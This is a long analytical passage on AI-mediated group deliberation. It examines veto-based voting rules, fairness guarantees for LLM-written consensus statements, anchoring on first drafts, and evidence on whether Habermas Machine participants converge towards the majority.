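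The number of candidates matters a great deal to a lone dissenter. The table shows how many candidates a coalition can veto in a group of five:

| Size of coalition | 4 candidates | 6 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Ewan would need Dev's support to veto any of four candidate statements, the number used in the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly, but with six he could always veto his last choice alone. An organiser who adopted this rule to protect lone dissenters would therefore have to show each group of five at least six statements, which means more reading for everyone.

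Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one candidate, but it often contains several. In Ianovski and Kondratev's simulations of five voters ranking four candidates at random, it contained 47% of the candidates on average, or about two of the four. A group therefore needs a way to choose among them. Ianovski and Kondratev propose "veto by consumption", in which each candidate starts as one unit and all voters eat at the same speed, each from the remaining candidate they rank lowest. In the voting-age example, three members start on D and two on A. D disappears first, then A, then C, leaving B as the winner.

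### Guarantees over every possible statement

A veto over four drafts is worth little if the model has written four bad ones. Chooi and colleagues therefore define the core in relation to everything the model might write. They treat the model as a source of random drafts, some more probable than others. A coalition *T* blocks a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set *S* to it, and

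probability that a draft falls in S > 1 − |T| / n + ε

where |T| is the number of people in the coalition and ε is a tolerance. With ε at 0.05, Dev and Ewan could block A if they both preferred more than 65% of the model's possible output to it. A higher tolerance makes blocking harder. Each statement has a critical ε, the smallest tolerance at which no coalition can block it, and a statement with a lower critical ε is better common ground.

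The tolerance is necessary because the original guarantee fails when the supply of statements is unlimited. If there is always another statement that everyone prefers, the whole group blocks every statement and the core is empty. Chooi and colleagues prove that with a positive tolerance ε, the surviving statements always make up at least a share ε of the model's output, so the core cannot be empty. At a tolerance of 0.1, the probability of finding a survivor would be at least 95% among 30 random drafts and at least 81% among the Habermas Machine's 16 drafts.

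Finding the surviving draft is harder. The researchers' method generates a large pool of drafts, then repeatedly picks a member at random and removes that person's least favourite until one draft is left. For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 10,800 drafts and almost as many vetoes. They prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The number does not grow with the population, which would help in a national consultation, but a group of five could not read 10,800 drafts, so a model would have to predict most of the vetoes.

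The method needed far fewer drafts in simulations. Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini play 100 people described in an existing set of invented American profiles, write a statement for each and rank all 100 statements on each person's behalf. The voting rules saw only 20 people and 20 statements. These were the critical ε values of the winners on abortion, one of the most polarising of the six topics:

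| Rule | Average | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.016 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.143 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.143 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.310 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 0.0865 | 0.334 |

The Schulze method did well on average. Its winners would have survived if every coalition had counted for about one percentage point less than its true share of the voters. The case for a guarantee rests on the bad elections: at the 99th percentile, the reduction needed was 14 points for Schulze and under two for veto by consumption. But each topic had only 40 simulated elections, so these figures depend on the worst one or two.

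The simulation may also understate the differences between the rules. The prompt asked each simulated person for a "bridging statement" that aimed to find common ground, so the ballots contained few of the one-sided texts that a veto is meant to exclude. The researchers report that the rules came in the same order in data from real elections and in the rankings by the Habermas Machine's participants.

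One suggested compromise is the Borda count, a simple points system. With four candidates, each first place earns three points, each second place two and each third place one. In the voting-age example, B beats A by ten points to nine. If Dev had ranked B third, as Ewan did, A would have won by nine points to eight, even though two members ranked A last. Under the veto rule, B would have won either way.

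Chooi and colleagues also had a model write common-ground statements without a vote. The model did well with a broad population and badly with a skewed one. When all the simulated voters were conservative and the topic was abortion, a model that had read 20 of their statements wrote new ones with an average critical ε of 0.23. That was worse than the 0.18 for a statement picked at random, and much worse than the 0.001 for one chosen by veto by consumption. A group whose views are unusual for the model therefore has particular reason to want a vote.

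### Building fairness into the writing

Blair and Larson object that voting comes too late, because the model's text already emphasises some points over others by the time anyone votes. They instead apply a fairness standard while the model is writing. The possible texts form a tree that branches at every token (a word or part of a word), and language models that stand in for the members score the branches.

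Their only proven guarantee applies to a lottery between complete texts. The method chooses each text's probability so as to maximise the product of the members' expected scores. Suppose there are two possible texts, three members who value only the first, and two who value only the second. If the first has probability *p*, the product is

p³ · (1 − p)²

which is highest when *p* is 0.6. The two dissenters therefore have a 40% chance of getting their text. Blair and Larson prove that no coalition could use its proportional share of the probability to make some of its members better off without making others worse off. This is fair before the draw, but afterwards one side has nothing. The method also has to consider every text in the tree, and the researchers tested the guarantee on artificial trees with only 81 possible texts.

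The search for a single statement is meant to find the text that best suits the worst-off member. It can miss that text because it keeps only a few promising openings at a time. Blair and Larson say they have no theoretical guarantee for this case.

Blair and Larson tested the search on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They scored each statement by its highest perplexity among the members' stand-ins. Perplexity is higher when a stand-in assigns the text a lower probability. The best version of the search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for choosing the best of four ordinary drafts and 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine that ran on the same model. The original machine's statements scored 15.69, though Blair and Larson note that this may be because a different model wrote them.

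The search lost its advantage over simpler methods in a second experiment, which used another model and five questions. Writing 50 ordinary drafts and keeping the one with the best worst-case score did slightly better, at 7.43 against 7.84. GPT-4.1's rankings of the statements on each member's behalf also favoured the best of 50. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing the draft that is best for its least satisfied reader, which a group could do without changing how the model writes.

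One of the winning texts also raises doubts about the score. Asked whether we are living in a golden age of democracy, two of the five members had said yes, and a third thought that most Western countries were doing comparatively well. The search's statement began, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". This contradicts at least two members, yet on that question the search had the best average score for the worst-off member. A stand-in can evidently assign a high probability to a sentence that the person it represents would reject. Blair and Larson compared a similar score with 42 people's ratings on abortion and found a correlation they describe as somewhat low.

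### What can go wrong with a veto

A guarantee based on predicted rankings can fail if a prediction is wrong. If the reward model wrongly placed A third on Dev's list instead of last, Dev and Ewan would no longer appear to share three drafts they prefer to A, and this one error would leave both unable to block it. Using the veto rule in the members' own vote avoids this problem, but the guarantee then covers only the few statements they see.

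The mix of drafts also matters. Suppose the model had written three near-copies of A and only one draft that Dev and Ewan liked. They could veto one copy, and another would win. The Habermas Machine's researchers chose the Schulze method to stop near-copies from splitting the vote. Under a proportional veto, the copies instead use up the minority's vetoes. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They point out that resistance to copies has a drawback too. If 99 drafts are neutral and one insults a minority, a slight majority that prefers the insulting draft can make it win.

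A veto can also favour a text that nobody wants. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which almost all the voters approve of almost all the options, but the only option in the core has no approval. This can happen in a group of five with six statements. Each member opposes a different one of the first five statements, ranks it last, and supports the other four. Everyone disapproves of the sixth statement and ranks it second from last. Each member then vetoes the statement they rank last, and the sixth wins. In a real group, the sixth statement might be a platitude about giving young people a voice, too empty for anyone to rank last.

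Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues study which options a society should permit, but their remedies could also work for statements. One remedy is to stop voters from helping to block an option they approve of. This would not help the group of five, whose members all disapprove of the statement they veto. A second remedy makes widely approved options harder to block and requires the options that remain to have majority approval, which would rule out the sixth statement. The Habermas Machine already collects ratings that could serve as approvals. However, requiring majority approval might leave a group with no statement at all.

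*Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes other possible compromises, a range of rules with a setting that trades majority power against minority protection. Somebody has to choose the setting, and members may try to exploit whichever rule they get. Ianovski and Kondratev show that a voter who expects the worst outcome in the core can quickly work out how to improve that outcome by submitting a false ranking.

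Neither Chooi and colleagues' method nor Blair and Larson's includes a critique step. A language model wrote the only critiques in either set of experiments, as part of the version of the Habermas Machine that Blair and Larson used for comparison. Critiques and vetoes could still complement each other. B exists because Dev explained his condition, and a veto could not have created it. Once critiques have put B on the ballot, they cannot get it chosen, but a veto can remove A. An experiment could test the combination by giving groups the same revised candidates and counting the members' rankings under both rules.

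### Recording a minority statement

Dissenters could instead have the right to add a text of their own. Judges on the US Supreme Court do this when they publish dissenting opinions alongside the majority's. In the voting-age group, A would go forward as the view of three members, followed by two additions:

> One of us would support votes at 16 only if schools first taught every pupil how politics works. Another opposes votes at 16 because the law treats people as adults at 18 and the voting age should match.

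Dev and Ewan can each check their own sentence, and neither needs the majority's permission or an accurate prediction of his vote. They need separate sentences because two people who veto a draft together may not share a position to put in writing.

The practice would partly answer the criticism, which *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes to Volpe, that AI mediation aims too much at consensus. It would also make it harder to present a majority's text as unanimous. But a right to dissent in writing gives the majority less reason to compromise. Amina, Ben and Carys might decide that Dev has had his say and keep A, even though they could have accepted B. Readers may also skip the written dissents.

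In a group of 1,000, hundreds of separate additions would be unreadable. Organisers could require a minimum number of supporters for each addition, or publish several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* mentions research by Fish and colleagues on selecting a set of statements that proportionally represents a population's opinions. Chooi and colleagues note that this approach can give minorities guarantees without finding common ground within any single statement.

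A minority statement is enough when a group only wants to tell a minister what people think. It helps much less when people must follow the text, as when housemates agree on rules, because the rule they object to still applies to them. A group could use both protections, choosing its main statement with a veto rule and letting anyone who disagrees with the result add a sentence. The voting-age group would then publish B, with a sentence from Ewan saying that he still opposes votes at 16.

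## How the first draft constrains the revisions

The voting-age group could choose draft B because the model had written four quite different revisions. Under any voting rule, a group can choose only from the texts the model wrote, and a model that revises an existing statement may not produce such a varied set. If every revision makes only small changes to the initial statement, the first vote largely determines what the group can agree to.

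### What would have happened otherwise

A group is anchored on the first draft if the same members, with the same opinions, would have finished with a different statement had they begun from a different draft, and if the final statements would differ in the same direction as the drafts. A close resemblance between the initial and revised statements does not prove anchoring, because the initial statement may have been good and the group might have reached the same text from any starting point.

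Position scores, which place a text on a line from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", offer one way to measure this. Suppose the voting-age group could discuss its question twice without remembering the first time, starting once from draft X and once from draft Y. The share of the gap between the drafts that survives revision is

a = (final score from X − final score from Y) / (score of X − score of Y)

If X scores 0.70 and Y scores 0.40, and the final statements score 0.60 and 0.48, then *a* is 0.12 / 0.30, or 0.4. A value of 1 would mean that the critiques left the whole gap in place, and 0 would mean that the starting point made no difference to the final score. A draft can also influence which arguments are in the final statement. X and Y could have the same score even if one covered work and tax and the other covered schools, so a full test would also record the arguments in each final statement.

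Some dependence on the first draft is legitimate. The members of a Habermas Machine group vote for their initial statement, and if they clearly prefer it to the alternatives, the revision ought to reflect that. A final statement is harder to defend if it depends on luck, such as which sixteen drafts the model happened to write or which of two nearly tied candidates won.

### How a first draft could persist

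Members may comment on what is in the draft and overlook what is missing. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments in which people saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers left out several major causes, people only slightly raised their estimates of how often the cause would be something not shown. Jess made a similar mistake in the invented group on the retirement age. She objected to a tax that no member had proposed, but didn't mention that the draft left out her own point, that people who lose a job at 64 rarely find another.

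The model may edit the existing draft instead of writing a new one. The Habermas Machine's reviser receives the winning initial statement, and critiques such as "Cut the last sentence" and "I'm happy with this" encourage small edits because they ask the model to keep most or all of that statement.

Even if the model writes a bolder statement built around another idea, four members who liked the initial statement will probably rank a light revision of it higher. The reward model takes their satisfied critiques as input and should predict this ranking, so the bolder statement may never be put to the group for a vote. X's collaborative notes system has an explicit rule to the same effect, with a very high bar for changing a note that contributors have found helpful.

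These possibilities need different remedies. Asking members better questions would not fix a vote that favours small changes, and a reviser that started from scratch would still miss a point that nobody had raised.

### The one-text procedure

Human mediators have long worked by revising a single draft. Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text* credits the method to Fisher, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*. In this one-text procedure, a mediator asks each side about its interests and drafts a proposal. The sides criticise the draft and the mediator rewrites it, as many times as necessary. *Try the One Text Procedure when negotiating* (2012) explains that the alternative is usually a contest in which each negotiator counts the concessions won from the other. With a mediator's draft, the sides can criticise the text without conceding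 anything, and neither has to commit until the mediator presents a finished version for a yes or a no.

Simmons writes that President Jimmy Carter used the method at Camp David in September 1978 to broker peace between Israel and Egypt. The summit resembled a Habermas Machine session in that the mediator mostly dealt with each party separately. In the Carter Center's *Camp David 25th Anniversary Forum* (2004), Carter recalled that Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat shouted and banged on tables for three days, and that he then kept them apart for ten. According to the U.S. State Department's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace*, the diplomat Harold Saunders prepared a draft on 9 September, the fifth day of the summit.

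The number of drafts that followed is uncertain. Fisher and Ury put it at about 23 in *Getting to Yes*. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit confirms that there were many. It describes a file of successive versions that the American ambassador to Israel kept, with his handwritten comments, but it gives no count and reports significant gaps in the official record.

The Camp David negotiations suggest that a single text does not always confine the parties to its first form. Hermann Eilts, the American ambassador to Egypt at the time, recalls in *Camp David Negotiations* (Eilts, Lewis and colleagues, 1994) that the Egyptians wanted an American proposal to negotiate from and received one. Begin refused a single document that covered both the Sinai peninsula and the West Bank and Gaza. Carter then persuaded Sadat to split it into two agreements, neither depending on the other.

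It also took a head of government who could walk out and a president willing to press the other side. The rest of the Egyptian delegation tried hard to reconnect the two documents and generally failed, so the new structure proved as hard to change as a first draft might have been. The negotiators also had resources that members of an online group lack. Aharon Barak, Israel's attorney general, told the reunion that his delegation had spent months preparing drafts and fallback positions. A Habermas Machine participant has five minutes to write an opinion and brings no draft. Barak also said that when the talks stalled, the negotiators looked for a new construction instead of continuing to push the old one.

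Whoever writes the draft also has influence. Carter did much of the drafting, and Barak and his Egyptian counterpart had to argue with him over the wording. "How much can you argue with the president of the United States?" Barak asked. Nobody owes a language model that kind of deference, but it still has a drafter's influence because only it can write the next version.

Fisher learned that people may give up on a shared text before they reach the part that might persuade them. Their critiques will then be about the opening. In *In Memoriam* (Bordone, 2013), a set of tributes, his colleague Danny Ertel describes how they advised both sides in El Salvador's civil war in the late 1980s. To show that they were neutral, they sent each side the same memo. It first explained why the rebels could not accept the president's demands, then why the president could not accept theirs, and ended with a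 proposal for talks. The rebels recognised their own view on the first page and kept reading with interest. The government stopped at that page, and Ertel and Fisher then found it harder to get permission to enter the country.

### Two clauses that work only together

Computer scientists would describe the one-text procedure as a form of local search, which starts from one solution, tries small changes to it, keeps those that improve it, and stops when no small change helps. It is like climbing in thick fog by only stepping uphill. The climber reaches the top of the nearest hill, which depends on where the climb began and may be far from the highest one.

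A small example shows how two people can get stuck. Moira has a shop on the high street and Stan lives behind it. They are negotiating over whether to ban cars from the street and whether to run a shuttle bus from a car park at the edge of town. The mediator's first draft does neither. The table shows how much better or worse off each of them would be under the other possibilities:

| Text | Moira | Stan |
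|---|---|---|
| Cars stay, no bus (first draft) | 0 | 0 |
| Cars banned, no bus | −3 | −2 |
| Cars stay, bus runs | −1 | −1 |
| Cars banned, bus runs | +3 | +2 |

If there were a ban but no bus, Moira would lose customers and Stan would have no easy way to get home with his shopping. A bus on its own would sit in traffic, and Moira and Stan would both pay for it through local taxes. With both changes, shoppers would arrive by bus in a quiet street.

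A mediator who changes one clause at a time first proposes the ban, then the bus, and Moira and Stan refuse both. There are no other single changes to try, so the first draft stands, even though they both prefer the text in the last row to it.

Now suppose the first draft had banned cars without providing a bus. Moira and Stan both like this draft less than the other one. But adding the bus would raise Moira from −3 to +3 and Stan from −2 to +2, so they would accept it and reach the best agreement, even though they started from a worse draft. If the mediator had first suggested letting the cars back in, however, they would have accepted that too and been stuck at zero.

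### What happened with a hundred clauses

Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, studied the same problem by simulating negotiations between two software agents over a contract with 100 possible clauses. Each clause is either in or out, which allows about 10³⁰ different contracts. The value of a contract to an agent is

U = Σ_i Σ_j H_ij · S_i · S_j

where S_i is 1 if the contract includes clause *i* and 0 if it does not, and H_ij is what the agent gains or loses when clauses *i* and *j* appear together. Where *i* and *j* are the same, H_ij is the value of the clause by itself. For Moira, the ban is worth −3 by itself and the bus −1, and having both adds 7, which gives the +3 in the table. In the simulation, every H_ij was a random number between −1 and +1, and each agent had its own set.

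The mediator starts with a random contract and switches one clause in or out. If both agents accept the result, it becomes the new baseline. If either rejects it, the mediator tries a different change to the last contract both accepted. The simplest agents, called hill-climbers, accept a contract only if it is better for them than the baseline.

Two hill-climbers reached contracts worth 98% of the best possible total for the pair when the clauses were independent, and about 87% when the clauses interacted. In a run that Klein and colleagues present as typical, the mediator found only two contracts that improved on the baseline for both agents.

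A first draft can also affect who benefits without much changing the total benefit. If both sides must agree to every change, a clause that one side wants and the other opposes stays as the first draft had it. When one side's gain from the clause is about equal to the other's loss, the total is almost the same whichever side the draft favoured. An efficient agreement can therefore still favour one side arbitrarily, because of how the first draft was written.

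The researchers' solution was to let the process pass through worse contracts on the way to better ones. They borrowed a technique called simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of metal. An agent that anneals will sometimes accept a loss. The companion article, *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003), gives the probability as

P(accept) = min(1, e^(−ΔU / T))

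where ΔU is the size of the loss and T is a "temperature" that falls as the negotiation goes on. At a temperature of 2, Moira would accept the bus by itself, a loss of 1, with a probability of 0.61. So would Stan, and the chance that both accept is 0.37. The ban would then be an improvement for both. At a temperature of 0.25, the chance that both accept the bus drops to about one in 3,000, and the agents have in effect become hill-climbers.

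Two annealing agents reached 98% of the best total even though the clauses interacted. But an agent that anneals can be exploited by one that does not, as these results show:

| Pairing | Total | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both climb | 86% | 73% | 74% |
| First climbs, second anneals | 86% | 99% | 51% |
| Both anneal | 98% | 84% | 84% |

The figures for individual agents are percentages of the best contract for that agent alone. An agent gets more by refusing every loss, whatever the other agent does, so two self-interested agents would both refuse and both end up worse off than if they had both accepted some losses. Klein and colleagues avoided this prisoner's dilemma by having the mediator sometimes keep working on a contract that one or both agents had rejected. The agents could still refuse losses, and the outcome rose to about 99% of the best total, provided that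 they told the mediator whether each acceptance or rejection was strong or weak.

These percentages are weak evidence of the size of the problem in a real group. The simulation used random numbers as preferences and had only two parties. Its results also measure how good the final contracts were, not how far apart two runs with the same agents would finish if they started from different contracts. The simulation does establish that, even with a fair mediator and honest answers, a process that keeps only immediate improvements can miss an agreement that everyone would prefer.

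### How far this applies to the Habermas Machine

Unlike the simulated mediator, a language model can rewrite a whole statement at once, and its participants can say more than yes or no. If Stan writes, "I'd ban the cars if there were a bus", the model can propose the ban and the bus together, a package that changing one clause at a time cannot reach. But somebody has to think of the package first, while reading a draft that mentions neither a ban nor a bus.

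The voting rule also helps. Because the Habermas Machine does not require unanimity, one member cannot keep a disputed sentence in place if the others want to change it, but a majority that likes the sentence can. The group also sees only one set of revisions, so it has one chance to move away from its initial statement, however large a step the model takes. By comparison, hill-climbing agents took roughly 100 proposals to settle down and annealing agents about 800.

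The group chooses the initial statement from a few candidates, which is a real protection against one badly chosen draft. Tessler, Evans and colleagues write that the model's larger pool of drafts, 32 in their example, should ideally span a diverse set of possible group opinions. The protection is weaker if the candidates resemble one another, which is likely when the same model writes them all and the same predicted votes determine which ones are shown.

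The reviser receives the members' original opinions again, alongside their critiques. The model can therefore still use Jess's point about losing a job at 64, even though nobody mentioned that the draft had left it out. This should weaken any anchoring that comes from what members overlook, but the model may still not use the point, particularly if the critiques are all about something else.

The experiments cannot show how much these safeguards achieve. No experiment in the main article by Tessler and colleagues randomly assigned first drafts to groups, and the one that withheld critiques from one version of the machine cannot isolate the effect of the winning draft. Revised statements did give dissenters more weight than initial statements did, so the text can change after the first draft. But a group that started from a different draft might have revised it just as much and still ended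 with a different statement.

Researchers could now look for weaker evidence of anchoring in the citizens' assembly. All its groups discussed the same nine questions, so some groups with similar opinions must have started from different initial statements. If their revised statements differed in the same way, researchers would have reason to suspect anchoring. This would not prove it, because opinions also shape the initial statement, and groups that look alike to a researcher may differ in ways that led to their different drafts.

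### A randomised test

Randomisation would remove this problem. After the members have written their opinions and ranked the candidates, the researchers would pick two that ranked about equally well but differ clearly in position or arguments. A coin toss would decide which of them the group critiques. The organisers could truthfully tell members that they would be commenting on one of the group's two leading drafts. Everything else would follow the usual procedure.

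Raters who did not know the result of the toss would then read the final statement and say which draft it more closely resembles. If the starting draft made no difference, raters would choose the critiqued draft half the time. This would hold even if one draft was closer to what the group wanted, because each draft was equally likely to be critiqued. A share well above half would be evidence of anchoring.

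The test does not need to be large. If the true share were 65%, about 85 discussions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50% at the usual significance level. In practice the test would need more than 85, because each group discusses three questions and its results may be related. The three main cohorts of the Habermas Machine experiments included 1,047 discussions.

The same experiment could help to locate the cause:

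- To test whether the model clings to the text, the researchers could give it the same opinions and critiques with and without the draft, and compare how far its revisions depart from the original.
- To test whether members overlook what is absent, they could ask half of the groups to list what a good statement should cover before showing them any draft.
- To test whether selection favours small changes, they could put light revisions and complete rewrites on the same ballot, without labels, after checking that independent readers think them equally good.

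The comparison with and without the draft requires no new participants. Researchers could run DeepMind's published opinions and critiques through any capable language model, but the results would apply to that model, not the one in the original experiments.

Anchoring could be strong and still do little harm. If members endorsed their final statements equally whichever draft they started from, and dissenters had the same weight in both statements, the group would have had two acceptable texts to choose from. The researchers should therefore also show each group the final statement that a similar group reached from the other draft. If members often preferred it to their own, the first draft would have kept them from a statement they liked better.

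### Loosening the hold of the first draft

The most direct remedy is to have the group critique two drafts that take different approaches. The model would revise both, and members would vote on all the revisions together. Moira and Stan might then see a draft that bans cars next to one that doesn't restrict them, and notice that a ban would require a bus. Using two drafts would roughly double the reading and writing, which is manageable in a 15-minute session but harder to sustain over many questions. The two drafts that members rank highest could both be versions of the majority's favourite, so it would be better to choose the second for how much it differs from the first.

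A mediator could go further and occasionally develop a draft that the group had ranked low, as the annealing mediator did. Klein and colleagues found that this tempts agents to exaggerate. When one agent called all its preferences strong and the other was honest, the exaggerator got 93% of its own best outcome and the honest agent got 66%. The researchers removed the advantage by limiting how many more times the mediator could overrule one agent for the other's benefit than the reverse. With a limit of three, the honest agent got 81% and the exaggerator 78%. To apply a similar limit in a group of five, the mediator would have to track who gained each time it departed from the vote, and members would need to trust its count.

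It would take less effort from participants if the model wrote some of the revised candidates from the opinions and critiques alone, without the initial statement. The model would first have to restate critiques that refer to particular sentences, because they would make little sense by themselves. For example, "Cut the last sentence" would become "I don't support higher taxes on the wealthy". A fresh draft may also lose wording that members liked or introduce errors that the first version didn't have, so fresh drafts should compete with ordinary revisions rather than replace them.

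The last remedy is to ask members what the statement should include before they see a draft. The Habermas Machine comes close by collecting opinions first, but members write those opinions to answer the policy question, not to list the points they would refuse to leave out. Jess could have written a line saying that any statement on retirement must mention older people who lose their jobs. When the draft arrived, the software could show her that line again and ask whether the draft covered it, so that she would be checking the draft against her own list.

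## Whether participants move towards the majority

Group members can end a session closer to agreement because the statement changed, because their own views changed, or both. Colin, the only member of the invented retirement-age group who wanted the pension age to rise to 68, might rate that position six out of seven before the session and four afterwards for any of several reasons.

### Four reasons to change a rating

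Ruth's point about nurses and builders may have persuaded Colin. In that case, it would have worked just as well if she had been the only other person in the group.

He may instead have taken the fact that four people out of five disagreed with him as evidence that he might have missed something. On a factual question this can be sensible. If each person independently has a 60% chance of being right about whether a higher pension age saves money, and four say no while Colin says yes, the odds that the four are right are (0.6 / 0.4)³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. But if all four are repeating the same newspaper article, they count as one opinion and the probability falls to 50%. On a question of values, it is much less clear what four votes are evidence of.

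Colin may also want to fit in. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard called this normative influence and distinguished it from informational influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence about reality.

Finally, he may still think the pension age should rise but no longer see the point of saying so. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) notes that people who believe they hold a minority view tend to stay silent. Everyone using the Habermas Machine is asked to write, but a discouraged member can still write very little or pick a rating near the middle.

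Majority pressure includes using the numbers as evidence, even when that is reasonable, and wanting to fit in. Giving up counts if Colin does it because he is outnumbered, but not if he is just tired after an hour of questions. Being persuaded by Ruth does not count. Two checks would help to tell these reasons apart:

| Why Colin moved | Would he move without learning the numbers? | Would he give the same rating privately a month later? |
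|---|---|---|
| Ruth's reasons persuaded him | Yes | Probably |
| He used the numbers as evidence | No | Probably |
| He wanted to fit in | Probably not | Probably not |
| He gave up | Only if he was tired | Probably not |

The main article on the Habermas Machine reports neither check, so its evidence on why people moved is indirect.

### How far positions moved

Tessler and colleagues measured convergence with a "group agreement" score, the gap between the share of members on one side of a question and the share on the other. A group split four to one scores 60 points (80 − 20), and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose over the session by 8.6 points in the first main cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third.

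In a group of five, one dissenter joining the majority raises the score by 40 points. The score would therefore rise by eight points on average if one dissenter joined the majority in every fifth discussion and nobody else changed sides.

The share of unanimous groups rose more noticeably, from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort, with similar changes in the other two. If each newly unanimous group had started with a single dissenter, these groups would account for about six of that cohort's 8.6 points of convergence. Some may have started with an undecided member instead, but much of the convergence could well have come from lone dissenters joining the majority.

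Participants moved in both directions. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Majority members outnumber dissenters by more than two to one, so if each change was one person switching sides, a dissenter was roughly three times as likely to switch as a majority member. This estimate is rough because undecided members can also join either side. Some of the gap would arise without any influence, since a person who ticks the wrong side by mistake will often look like a lone dissenter and then appear to switch when they correct the mistake.

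People in the majority can also move, by becoming surer of what they already thought. The researchers recoded everyone's ratings as support for the majority's position and found that these ratings rose on average (coefficient 0.52, standard error 0.08, in the first cohort). They compared this to "parallel belief updating", in which people on both sides shift in the same direction. For example, Amina's rating of votes at 16 could rise from five to six while Ewan's rises from one to two, leaving them as far apart as before.

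The citizens' assembly offers some evidence that participants do not simply move towards the larger side. On five of its nine questions, the researchers found some evidence that participants across the groups shifted in the same direction. Two of these shifts were towards positions that less than half of participants supported at first. Agreement that Britain should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%, and agreement that it should encourage national pride rose from 42% to 57%. However, participants could also give a neutral rating, so opponents of these positions did not necessarily outnumber supporters. The statistical evidence on national pride was also marginal. The other three shifts, on prisons, the minimum wage and net zero, were towards the side that already had most support.

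Views on Brexit did not change. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* describes a discussion at which Tessler called the shifts small but significant and said that views on deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected. People presumably hold such views more confidently and have already heard the main arguments, so both persuasion and pressure should have less effect.

A slanted model could also have moved everyone in one direction, so the researchers checked whether groups whose statements leaned towards agreeing with a position were more likely to move towards agreeing with it. They found no significant relationship (coefficient 0.11, p = 0.15).

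### What members said about their own views

After each question, participants reported whether their view had changed. They said it had moved closer to the group's opinion in 30.1% of rounds, had not changed in 60.3% and had moved in some other way in 4.6%. When asked which text best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement in 66.6% of rounds and their own original opinion in 33.3%.

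Together these answers imply that, in at least 27% of rounds, a participant reported no change of view and still preferred the group's text to their own. This may be harmless, since the machine writes clearly and a person who spent five minutes on a paragraph could easily find that the group's text puts their own view better. But the group's text also contains other people's views, and a participant who adopts it as their own may have changed their view more than they noticed.

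Tessler and colleagues also found that the more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more closely their later position tracked the rest of the group's starting position. They suggest that finding a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift their perspective. That is a natural interpretation, but the correlation could also arise if participants endorsed the statement and moved towards the group because they wanted to fit in, or because they had changed their minds for some other reason.

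### Reading opinions without a mediator

A group statement contains other people's arguments, and reading those arguments might be enough to make people converge. To test this, the researchers recruited another 372 participants in 75 groups, who read and rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement. Their average group agreement changed by −0.5 points (95% interval about −3 to +2), which was significantly different from the change in the main cohorts (p = 0.006).

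A participant who reads the other four opinions can count how many people disagree, whereas a member of an ordinary Habermas Machine group has to infer this from phrases such as "most of us". If the pressure of knowing the numbers were enough to move people, the participants who could count should have converged at least as much as the others, but they converged less.

The statements may have worked partly or wholly through social pressure rather than persuasion. A statement may be more persuasive than four separate opinions because it combines the reasons and removes the weak ones. But it is also written as "we", and members know that the group voted for it. Colin might feel no need to agree with four strangers but still feel awkward about being the only person to reject an agreed text, which the groups that only read opinions didn't have.

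The researchers also tested whether members moved because they kept seeing statements that favoured the majority. For each discussion, they calculated the fraction of group statements with position scores on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. This fraction did not predict how far members moved towards the majority (coefficient 0.058, standard error 0.07, p = 0.37). The researchers conclude that any movement was due to the content of the statements, not mere exposure to the majority's view.

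The result does not fully support the conclusion. With that standard error, the true coefficient could plausibly lie between about −0.08 and 0.20, so a modest effect remains possible. The position scores are also noisy, which tends to hide real relationships. Most importantly, repetition is only one way to apply pressure. Colin can learn that he is outnumbered from a single statement that begins "Most of us do not think", and three more would add little.

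### A text that moves one way and people who move the other

Revised statements gave dissenters more weight than initial ones did (0.36 against 0.29), yet participants on average moved towards the majority. This is partly because a revised statement is still closer to the majority's view than to the dissenters', so if everyone moves towards it, the dissenters have further to move.

In the invented voting-age group, the four supporters' opinions averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes"). Ewan's opinion scored 0.20 and the revised statement scored 0.55. If all five members move a fifth of the way towards the statement, Ewan rises by 0.07, to 0.27, and the others fall by an average of 0.03, to 0.67, so Ewan moves more than twice as far. If everyone moved all the way, they would finish at 0.55, slightly on the "yes" side. The group would then count as unanimous for the majority's position,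 even though Ewan's opinion had extra weight in the statement.

But this does not explain why the real participants' average moved towards the majority. In the example, the group's average moves slightly towards Ewan, from 0.60 to 0.59, because the statement gives his view more than a fifth of the weight. For the average to move the other way, Ewan would have to cover at least 1.7 times as large a fraction of his distance to the statement as the others do. Alternatively, the supporters might become more confident because the statement mostly agrees with them, rather than move towards it.

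Text scores and ratings are different measures, so the arithmetic can only show which explanations are possible. Majority pressure would make dissenters move further than the majority, but so would better arguments on the majority's side, or dissenters having more new arguments to read. A concession to dissenters might also have this effect. Someone who opposed votes at 16 and then helped to add a condition about political education might tick "somewhat agree" afterwards with that condition in mind, although the one-line position he is rating doesn't mention it. His rating would then have changed because the text had first moved towards his view.

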